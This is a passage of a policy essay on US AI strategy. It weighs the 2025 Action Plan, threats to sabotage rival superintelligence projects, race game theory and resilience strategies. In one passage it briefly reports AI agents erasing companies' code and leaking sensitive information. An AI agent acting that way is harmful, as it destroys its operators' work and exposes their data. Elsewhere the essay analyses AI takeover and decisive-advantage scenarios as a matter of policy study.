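Progress was quickest on exports and construction. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and keep what he considers ideological bias out of the models that agencies buy. Under the export order, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, groups of companies propose packages that run from chips to applications. The Commerce Department selects some for federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for scientific research, and in December he signed an order against state AI laws.

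Military adoption has also moved from recommendation to practice. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum reports that eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The memorandum turned several of the plan's suggestions into orders with deadlines. Agencies had 90 days to produce a roadmap for secure computing facilities, and 120 days to speed up purchases of new models and set up partnerships to help companies protect their technology. The memorandum also directed the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI a priority.

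All those deadlines had passed by early October 2026. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a secret government plan to sabotage foreign projects. Such a plan would still not deter rivals, who can only respond to a threat they know about.

The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists an order to promote AI exports but none to require location checks on chips or to control parts for chipmaking machines. The Commerce Department could do either without a presidential order, so the list does not show whether the administration has acted on them. It does suggest that the president himself has paid more attention to promoting exports than to these controls.

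The largest change since 2025 is in how the government treats new models at home. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. The tasks it set agencies for the first month included better protection for military networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the order also asks companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Curi's sources told her that by October the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

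Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". That seems right for domestic policy, within limits. The reviews are voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The caution also does not extend to the race with China, and the government can still intend to build the strongest model while inspecting its own more closely.

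No newer national strategy had replaced the Action Plan by December 2026, and the official website still presented it as the administration's strategy in October. A national cyber strategy and a framework for AI legislation, both from March, did not replace the plan, and the June memorandum replaced only a Biden-era document on AI in national security. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the list omitted the open-weight models the plan had promoted.

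Even sympathisers have found the plan incomplete. RAND researchers wrote in November 2025 that relatively little attention was going to a comprehensive national strategy, and Mahmood, who supports American dominance, made a similar complaint six months later. Mahmood wants the government to track AI capabilities in real time, widen the American lead, deny the technology to adversaries, and prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics. Such preparation matters because a lead over China offers little protection against a weapon that terrorists can copy.

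Mahmood's plan also revives something close to the strategy's threat by calling for a toolkit to "track, assess, and potentially disable foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities". Foreign adversaries would have to prove, by technical means, that they were not using AI to threaten American lives. Hendrycks and Khoja also want projects open to inspection, but Mahmood does not offer to let China inspect American projects in return.

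The plan may be revised. In early October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027. According to Curi, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that regulation would slow development. Both sides want to keep America ahead. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping in November suggests cooperation with China instead.

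The task force's name comes from an order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The change may be only branding, but MAIM depends on governments being able to say which projects they will not tolerate. An American official who now promised Beijing not to build superintelligence would, in the government's own vocabulary, be promising not to build AI.

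### Where the two documents would lead to different decisions

Carrying out either document would mostly involve the same work on chip factories, drone suppliers, AI for the armed forces and chip export controls. The two would lead to different decisions about how exposed America leaves its own AI projects and how it responds to those of others.

Data centre security is already such a case. The plan calls for military and intelligence data centres that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and the June memorandum offers companies help with the physical and cyber security of theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides' data centres to stay vulnerable. Past a certain point, making American laboratories safer from Chinese sabotage, as the plan intends, would undermine their strategy.

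Suppose an American company was ready to hand its research over entirely to AI systems. A government following the strategy would have to stop the company or expect China to try. Under the Action Plan, officials might review the resulting model and would try to protect it from spies, but they would have no instruction to prevent the work. An administration that needs to win would also have a reason to help. If a Chinese company did the same, the strategy would call for a warning and then, if necessary, covert sabotage. The Action Plan would offer better intelligence and, presumably, faster American development.

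The documents would also lead to different responses if Beijing offered to open its largest data centres to American inspectors in return for access to American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja would want Washington to accept, because they expect the standoff they describe to end in arrangements of this kind. The plan gives officials no reason to accept, since it treats secrecy about American technology as part of the American lead. Mahmood would have officials ask for access to the Chinese data centres without opening American ones.

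## The case that national buildups feed the race

The United States and China could fall into a security dilemma even if both wanted only to be safe, because intentions are hard to check and may change under a new leader. Critics can therefore argue against national buildups without assuming that any government wants to dominate the others.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether a national buildup feeds a race depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

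Attack can have the advantage in two senses. First, it may be cheaper than defence. If a country has to spend more than a dollar on defence to cancel each dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack, neither can feel safe without being the stronger, and they will probably race. Second, with the forces both countries already have, striking first may be better than waiting to be attacked, which makes a crisis dangerous even between countries that would prefer peace. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can have the same effects. In 1914 Europe's general staffs held that belief and hurried to mobilise, although machine guns and trenches in fact favoured defence.

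If outsiders can tell attack from defence, a frightened country can protect itself without threatening others by building fortresses. A neighbour that buys siege guns instead reveals that it intends to attack. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. If defence has the advantage, countries can tolerate much more ambiguity, because a neighbour's extra forces would not gain it much.

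### Chip factories, data centres, drones and cyber tools

Several scholars apply this kind of reasoning to AI in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, a lower bar than superintelligence. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the security dilemma worse because rivals cannot count a country's AI capabilities as they can count missiles. Much of the country's progress is in data and private code that they cannot see.

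A chip factory cannot attack anyone, so the nearest thing to a first strike is reaching superintelligence first. If that would bring lasting dominance, as both Aschenbrenner and "Superintelligence Strategy" suggest it might, a rival that fell behind could not catch up by spending more later. Outsiders also cannot tell a defensive chip from an aggressive one, since the same chip can run hospital software or an intelligence recursion. On the strategy's own assumptions, then, chip factories come close to Jervis's worst case. They are less alarming because they take years to build, which gives a rival time to respond, and because a factory that only replaces imports from Taiwan adds nothing to America's supply of chips in peacetime. But Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in his chapter that separate Chinese and Western supply chains could make computing power harder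 to track and leave governments with less reason to negotiate.

Data centres are easier to attack than to defend. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out that an AI industry has many weak points and that protecting some may achieve little, because an attacker can target the others. Some attacks would also cost very little. Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on the attacker's advantage, which in Jervis's theory is normally a source of danger. Sabotage destroys a project but, unlike invasion, gives the attacker no territory, so a government has less to gain from striking early, though it could still have a reason to strike before its rival's project succeeds. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Brundage doubts that outside observation alone would reveal whether it is doing civilian or military work.

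Drones probably favour defence, at least on land. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, reasons in his chapter that an attacker must cross open ground to take territory, so better surveillance and targeting hurt the attacker more. Drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances, although they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone is meant for attack or defence. Ukraine, which was defending itself, smuggled drones deep into Russia to strike airfields. If Fearon is right that drones help defenders more, this ambiguity matters less than it does for chips, and a drone buildup is among the safer measures on the strategy's list.

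Cyber tools are the hardest to classify as offensive or defensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair or exploit them, and a government can't show a rival its best methods of attack without giving the rival a chance to block them. Fearon thinks cyberattack could even mildly favor peace if both sides were equally good at it, because neither could trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation. But if one country could disable another's communications while keeping its own safe, its conventional forces would become much more dangerous, at least for a time. The strategy recommends more of these tools, and rivals would struggle to tell whether America meant to use them to sabotage a dangerous AI project or to start a war.

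### What each side wants most

Whether a buildup does harm also depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this as a game between two countries. Each either develops AGI at an ordinary pace or accelerates by moving resources away from safety. One country is certain to get AGI first, which is worth A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it afterwards. If either country accelerates, both lose c from the added danger of accidents, misuse and war. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the ordinary pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

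Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. A country that races alone then has a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 2, which averages 8 before subtracting an amount for the danger. The table shows the average results when that amount is 1 and when it is 3.

| What the two countries do | Danger costs each 1 | Danger costs each 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | Racer 7, other 3 | Racer 5, other 1 |
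| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger lowers each country's score by 1, each does best by racing while the other holds back. If the other races, racing is still the better choice, because it brings 5 instead of 3. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Each still has a 50% chance of being first, the same as if neither had accelerated, but both now live with the danger. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

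When the penalty for danger is 3, each country most prefers that both hold back. A lone racer gets only 5, so neither country has a reason to race if the other holds back. But if one country expects the other to race, it should race too, because it would get 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. This is the structure of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

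Racing alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 2. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, restraint can last as long as each country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain divided by c. In the example c is 3, so each must think that chance is more than two-thirds.

Under these conditions, a new American chip factory may be harmless or may start a race, depending on how confident China remains that America will hold back. If the factory reduced that confidence from 90% to 75%, China would still do better by holding back itself. If the same factory, built with the same intentions, reduced it from 80% to 60%, China would race, America would have to follow, and both countries' payoffs would drop from 6 to 3.

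A buildup can also change the payoffs of the game. Suppose that large reserves of chips make a sudden dash more effective, so that a cautious country's chance of being first falls from 25% to 10%. Racing alone then yields 6.2 even after subtracting 3 for the danger, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint, so a country would gain by racing even if it trusted its rival to hold back. The threat of sabotage has the opposite effect. If it raised the cautious country's chance to 40%, a lone racer would get only 5.8 even after subtracting just 1 for the danger, and restraint could last. This is probably the best mathematical case for the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it requires the threats to reduce the advantage of racing by more than the chips increase it.

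The game leaves out a good deal. In it, accelerating means cutting back on safety, which neither requires a new factory nor necessarily follows from building one. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree about the size of the danger. If America puts the danger at 1 and China puts it at 3, America will race, and China, knowing this, will race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

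In Abraham and colleagues' longer version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 1 and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint fails unless holding back earns at least 1 more per round than racing. If the chance is 10%, a difference of about 0.11 is enough. Restraint is therefore hardest when both governments think AGI is close, or when developing AI quickly makes a lot of money straight away.

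### Whether restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) put the case for restraint in an especially strong form in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security in November 2026. They argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. In the table, that is correct when the danger is set at 3 and both sides are confident enough. When the danger is set at 1 and the countries choose only once, both would gain from mutual restraint, but each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The claim therefore depends on how dangerous the governments believe advanced AI is and on whether each can detect the other cheating.

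Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. In the simplest of Root's games between America and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both countries choose sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues also treat shared danger as important, although their repeated game leaves more room for restraint. Root's simplest game is also awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who count on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, because sabotage is the bad outcome in which both countries get stuck.

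Fear can sustain a race that both sides think is reckless. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this the "suicide region," where Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. In the table, they are in the bottom right-hand cell, with 3 each, and neither can leave it unless the other does too.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries could leave the race without being friends. To hold back, each would need confidence that the other is also constrained, and Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide it. So far there is little basis for that confidence. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, Trump and Xi told their officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for AI talks. Four months later, the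 headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) still described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

Another way to restore confidence is to make military AI easier to recognise. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. This would directly address Jervis's concern about telling attack from defence. It would help more with drones than with a bid for superintelligence, which could run on civilian hardware in a commercial data centre until very late.

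### How much there is to win

In all of these games, coming first brings a large reward. Fearon thinks governments exaggerate that reward. To cancel the effects of nuclear weapons, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one strike or stop every weapon that survived. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. A country facing a perfect missile shield could hide bombs in its rival's cities instead.

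Fearon does not expect wealth to provide a decisive advantage either. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made America vastly richer, America would still have no safe way to conquer North Korea. Fearon concludes that the chance of a decisive advantage is too small to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. He makes an exception for limited military gains, for instance if China used better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

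Fearon's argument weakens the cases both for and against a buildup. If an AI lead can't overcome nuclear weapons, China need not fear for its survival when America builds chip factories. But leaders may not believe this, and Mueller stresses that their beliefs about AGI affect stability more than the facts do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a sudden AGI breakthrough. The participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the usual government procedures.

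Players have behaved similarly in a board game about the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that players acting as governments sometimes used military force when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying its system. Those acting as technology companies told governments that they put safety first but often neglected it in private. The game is weak evidence about real governments because players don't suffer the consequences of war, but it suggests that people who accept the premise of a decisive race see attack as a natural response to losing.

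There is better evidence that competition reduces caution, though it comes from companies. Brundage observed in 2025 that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. More efficient testing may explain some of the change, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects the same pressure on governments to make several kinds of crisis more likely, including a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a clash before any human can stop it.

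Kreps draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. She thinks the long period before AGI is the dangerous part, and that developing AGI quickly but fairly openly would reduce the chance of misjudgement. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which already looks too long. Her argument also depends on a degree of openness that a race discourages, because a government trying to win has reasons to hide how well it is doing.

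The missile defence dispute with Russia is an example of this cycle between nuclear powers. According to Fearon, Russia seems to have developed new ways of delivering nuclear weapons partly because of American missile defences and America's withdrawal from the treaty that limited them. One of these is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances. Russia responded to what American defences might become, although they had not made a first strike on Russia practical.

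### The replies

Defenders of buildups often say that rivals would build anyway. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes this view, while arguing that the two countries can still make the race safer. The claim that rivals would build anyway is a sound reason for a single government to race, because in both columns of the table a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. But each side in a security dilemma can say this about the other, so it mostly restates the problem. It is a good answer to the critics only if China would build just as much whatever America did. If part of China's effort is a response to American measures, American restraint would lead to some Chinese restraint.

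Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must therefore be prepared to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. A buildup designed to preserve an American lead makes such a deal harder to reach.

The reply that weakness also invites attack is better, because it is inconsistent with the assumption that both sides want only safety. Jervis himself took it seriously. Arms that would frighten a nervous rival may restrain a greedy one, and a government often cannot tell which it faces. The reply is persuasive for drones that could help defend Taiwan, but much less persuasive for chip factories. No country is likely to invade America for having fewer chips, and America could sabotage a Chinese bid for superintelligence without having the most chips. It could also make its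 own industry better able to survive an attack, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on a different reply, that a race for wealth is not a race for dominance. This answers the critics on measures that a rival can see are economic, such as laws governing AI agents or policies that share the gains from automation. It does not answer them on chips, because they ask how Beijing could know that America, even if it wants chips for growth, would never use them for anything else.

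Fearon's view of nuclear weapons could make the reply work even for chips. If no amount of computing power can overcome a nuclear arsenal, a rival does not need to know what the chips are for. But Hendrycks and colleagues cannot easily use this argument. They want states to threaten sabotage because they think superintelligence might make nuclear weapons useless.

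## The case for strength as resilience

A country that could live with coming second in AI would have less reason to race. The game devised by Abraham and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much less. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that races, a country gains 2 by racing alone. If coming second were worth 7, it would gain only 0.75. Two countries that each counted the danger as a loss of 1 would then do best if both held back, though both would have raced when second place was worth 2.

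Supporters of resilience want to make coming second in AI bearable. They would strengthen a country so that it keeps working and stays independent through a rival's breakthrough, a cyberattack or a serious accident. Some of their measures, such as better security for laboratories, also appeal to advocates of American dominance.

The approach has two problems under the same arithmetic. First, American preparations do not change what second place is worth to China. If that stayed at 2, China would still race, and America would then do better by racing too. The approach therefore works fully only if both countries become more resilient, so Washington should want Chinese power grids, as well as American ones, to survive a shock. Second, preparing for accidents makes the danger less harmful, and that harm is what makes restraint attractive. If the harm fell from 1 to 0.5, racing would again be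 the better choice, even with second place worth 7.

### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller published their "AGI Rideout" strategy at RAND in April 2026. The name echoes a term from nuclear planning. A nuclear force can ride out an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate, so its commanders can wait to confirm that an attack is real instead of firing at the first warning.

Frelinger and Mueller want a similar steadiness for AI. The United States would make its AI industry so hard to disrupt that a rival would see little point in attacking it, and would develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. They say the priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

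Mueller had already examined the protective half of resilience in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An attacker could target laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. Defenders can intercept attacks, hide or harden the targets, keep spare capacity (some of it in allied countries) and prepare to rebuild. Hardening may mean using concrete to protect a data centre from missiles, or it can mean protecting researchers from bribery or assassination.

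All this deters by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack would probably fail. Mueller adds that denial works only if trying is expensive. A missile strike is expensive, but some attacks on AI cost so little that a government might as well try them even with a tiny chance of success. He therefore also values better ways of tracing covert attacks, since a government cannot credibly threaten an attacker it cannot identify.

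The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly right, because a data centre that survives an attack can't destroy the attacker's cities as a surviving submarine could. Protecting the AI industry reduces what an attacker can gain, but the threat of retaliation has to come from elsewhere. America's conventional and nuclear forces probably provide enough of a threat to deter a large missile attack. They are much less useful against untraceable sabotage of a training run.

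The other half of Rideout, countering new weapons, addresses America's own fears. If the armed forces could answer a Chinese advance in drones within months, Washington would have less reason to strike before China deployed them. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* likewise expects AI to help countries build defences that make everyone less vulnerable, though perhaps only after a period of competition in offensive weapons. Neither proposal removes that period, which could be dangerous.

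According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and call Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy". The reviewer doubts the cost claim, and Mueller's own chapter supports that doubt. A government pays for protection in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient.

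The reviewer also thinks it is contradictory to reject MAIM because governments cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI, and then rely on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI. But a mistake under MAIM could do far more harm. An analyst who wrongly reports a new Chinese weapon may cause the Pentagon to waste money on a countermeasure, while a similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

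### Reassurance during a gradual transition

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. America would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for AI-related shocks through stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services in a degraded state, among other measures.

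Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, concedes that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Dispersed and hardened data centres would reduce the need for trust, because a broken promise would do less damage. His investment goal, staying level, is more modest than the dominance sought in the AI Action Plan, but a Chinese official would have trouble telling which goal heavy spending was meant to serve.

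The proposal rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a scientific result and a working product or weapon. In that case, there would be no single moment when one country could subdue the rest, and the greater danger would be a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that damages infrastructure without anyone intending it. A threat to bomb data centres offers little protection against either.

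If an intelligence recursion is possible, the forecast looks much less safe. A rival that gained several years' progress in a few months could develop weapons that America couldn't counter, even if its power stations still worked. The anonymous reviewer makes much the same objection to Rideout, that surviving the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance". Mazarr's point about manufacturing still helps, because a country that has designed a missile shield still has to build it. But that delay would have to be long enough for the second country to catch up, which depends on how large a lead the recursion produced. Delaney is right to emphasize the size of the lead, since reaching superintelligence a week early would not decide anything.

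### Accidents and the long race

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still end up benefiting more from it. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems where failures can combine in unforeseen ways and operators have little time or spare capacity to correct them. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites cases in which agents erased companies' code or leaked sensitive information. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

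Jackson would therefore judge countries by net benefit, which is the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another and both gain 10 units of benefit a year from it, but the first loses 4 a year to accidents and the second loses only 2. The first then nets 6 a year and the second 8. Eight years after the first country started, both have accumulated 48, and from then on the second is ahead.

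The later starter trails for eight years, and it benefits from its better safety record only if the leader does not use that time to disarm it or shut it out of the market. Jackson concentrates on futures between abundance and catastrophe, where this kind of patient competition is possible. He gives a good reason to invest in safety to a country that can survive being second, but he does not show that a country can.

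The claim that managing accidents well is a competitive advantage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for resilience, because such an advantage would give a government some reason to keep its best methods to itself. Yet the pressure to race falls most when China is resilient too, and some accidents would cross borders through shared software and supply chains. On balance, America would probably gain by sharing most of what it learned about preventing accidents.

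The metaphor of a long race comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He argues in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it faces a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) rejects comparisons with the atomic bomb and the moon landing, because AI has no obvious endpoint and its benefits have to reach classrooms and factories as well as battlefields. Lawfare adds that rivals can copy digital technology quickly, so a temporary lead brings little reward.

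Open models catch up quickly, which supports the point about copying, at least for models that companies sell or publish. A laboratory in the middle of an intelligence recursion would have strong reason to keep its newest models private, and spies might not steal them in time. The case for diffusion is therefore stronger for ordinary economic competition than for an intelligence recursion, the event MAIM is meant to prevent.

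Diffusion also creates a vulnerability, because when hospitals, banks and factories all depend on AI, an attack on a few data centres can stop much of the economy. A country that followed Ding's advice would therefore need to follow Jackson's too.

### The dispute with mutual assured AI malfunction

Mueller and Mazarr had argued against MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary written with Iskander Rehman and dated 13 March 2025. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr later summarised their argument, they thought the threat lacked credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no clear point at which to attack, and doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that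 reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which is a reason to hurry.

Another of their objections is that retaliation against AI projects alone would not deter a country that is behind. Mueller's 2025 chapter cites the commentary's comparison with chess, in which a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If China wrecked the leading American project and America wrecked a weaker Chinese one in return, China would be less far behind than before. MAIM is therefore most likely to lead to actual sabotage when one side has a large lead, which is also when the threat seems most necessary.

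Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government might attack on poor intelligence whatever its official doctrine, and agreed warnings and inspections could give it better information. They also rejected the charge that sabotage is coercive, because they regarded the bid for total dominance as the aggressive act. This is a fair reply about motives, but it does less to answer the practical objection. A government that has publicly promised and prepared for sabotage is under more pressure to act on an ambiguous report than one that has promised to hold back.

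Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say it needs to work only for some years, until states can agree on a system with better verification.

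The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Mazarr rejects MAIM but calls it "compelling", and he accepts the need to keep investing in AI, watch foreign projects closely and cooperate against terrorists. Mueller favours talks with China on shared risks, and he lists deliberately exposed AI infrastructure among the ways to reassure a rival. But he points out that a country cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", which means giving up much of the protection that Rideout would provide.

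### A hardened economy with exposed frontier projects

One compromise is to protect everything except the projects that MAIM threatens. This works for much of society. Vaccine stocks, backup generators in hospitals and software repairs at a water company help people through an AI-related disaster without making a bid for superintelligence harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept the value of societal resilience.

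The compromise does not work for computing power. Suppose sabotage destroys the chips behind a dangerous project, and replacing them would normally take a year. If the country has plenty of similar chips in commercial data centres and the government has the right to use them, the project might resume after two months. The spare capacity that keeps banks running after an attack would then also cut ten months from the delay that sabotage was meant to impose. Domestic chip factories create the same conflict more slowly, by making lost chips easier to replace.

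A rival facing that resilience might conclude that sabotage was no longer worth the trouble, as Frelinger and Mueller hope, or it might plan a larger attack that included the commercial data centres. Its choice would depend mainly on how much it feared coming second. A government that expected to survive an American lead would probably give up on sabotage, but one that expected to lose its independence would plan the larger attack. Rideout is therefore safest when the rival is also resilient, and it becomes more dangerous as the rival grows more desperate.

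Leaving only the frontier projects exposed is difficult in practice too. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, which makes deliberate weakness hard to arrange. A company also cannot leave a flaw in its software for Chinese intelligence alone, because criminals and other governments could find it. Physical exposure is easier to limit, since few countries could fire a missile at Texas. A government could keep its largest training sites above ground and far from cities while closing the gaps in their software, but this would push rivals towards missiles.

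A partial version of the compromise is still possible. Governments could harden public services freely, tell each other where their largest clusters are, and agree to limit how much commercial computing power a frontier project could take over in an emergency. Those limits would require inspections, and they would conflict with the Action Plan's proposal to give the Pentagon priority access to cloud companies' computers.

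### What would change in the competitiveness measures

Applied to the strategy's list, the arguments of Mueller, Mazarr and Jackson lead to roughly these changes.

| Measure | Under a resilience strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories at home | Keep, but count allied factories too | Supply has to survive a shock, wherever the chips come from |
| Drones and command systems | Favour defensive systems and rapid countermeasures | A rival's new weapon gives it a shorter advantage |
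| Cyberattack | Keep for retaliation, drop as a means of stopping AI projects | Plans for pre-emptive sabotage make crises more dangerous |
| Immigration of AI scientists | Keep | It helps a country stay level |
| Law for AI agents | Keep, and judge it by the accidents it prevents | Fewer accidents mean a larger net benefit |
| Political stability | Expand | A divided society copes badly with shocks |

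Political stability gains the most importance when strength is understood as resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues cover it briefly at the end of their list, while RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a newsletter on Mazarr's work, puts the competitiveness of whole societies ahead of having the best models. Mazarr's domestic programme includes AI skills for the public, more expertise in government, less bureaucracy, and laws to improve the quality of public information. America could carry out all of it whether or not China did the same.

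Chip factories are harder to classify. A resilience strategy would pay for enough capacity to get through a crisis. It would not need to keep China behind, so it would drop the original paper's goal of a "decisive" Western lead in chips. In peacetime the two policies might produce identical factories, so China would have to tell them apart by how America used its export controls and how much computing power America kept in reserve.

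## What Cold War competition under nuclear deterrence shows

For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from nuclear war while competing in almost everything else, and they never went to war with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that great powers can do the same with AI. But the two countries also competed in building the nuclear weapons that deterrence relied on, so whether the precedent supports this hope depends on how the competition affected deterrence.

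### Competition outside the nuclear balance

In April 1950, less than eight months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, completed *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)*, a secret National Security Council paper for President Truman. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a heavy surprise attack with atomic weapons, and it called for much larger American forces. Until then, the United States had relied mainly on economic aid and diplomacy for containment, its policy of stopping Soviet expansion without a general war. The introduction to an online edition of the paper credits it with helping to militarise containment. American defence spending roughly tripled in three years, although the Korean War, which began in June 1950, would have raised it anyway.

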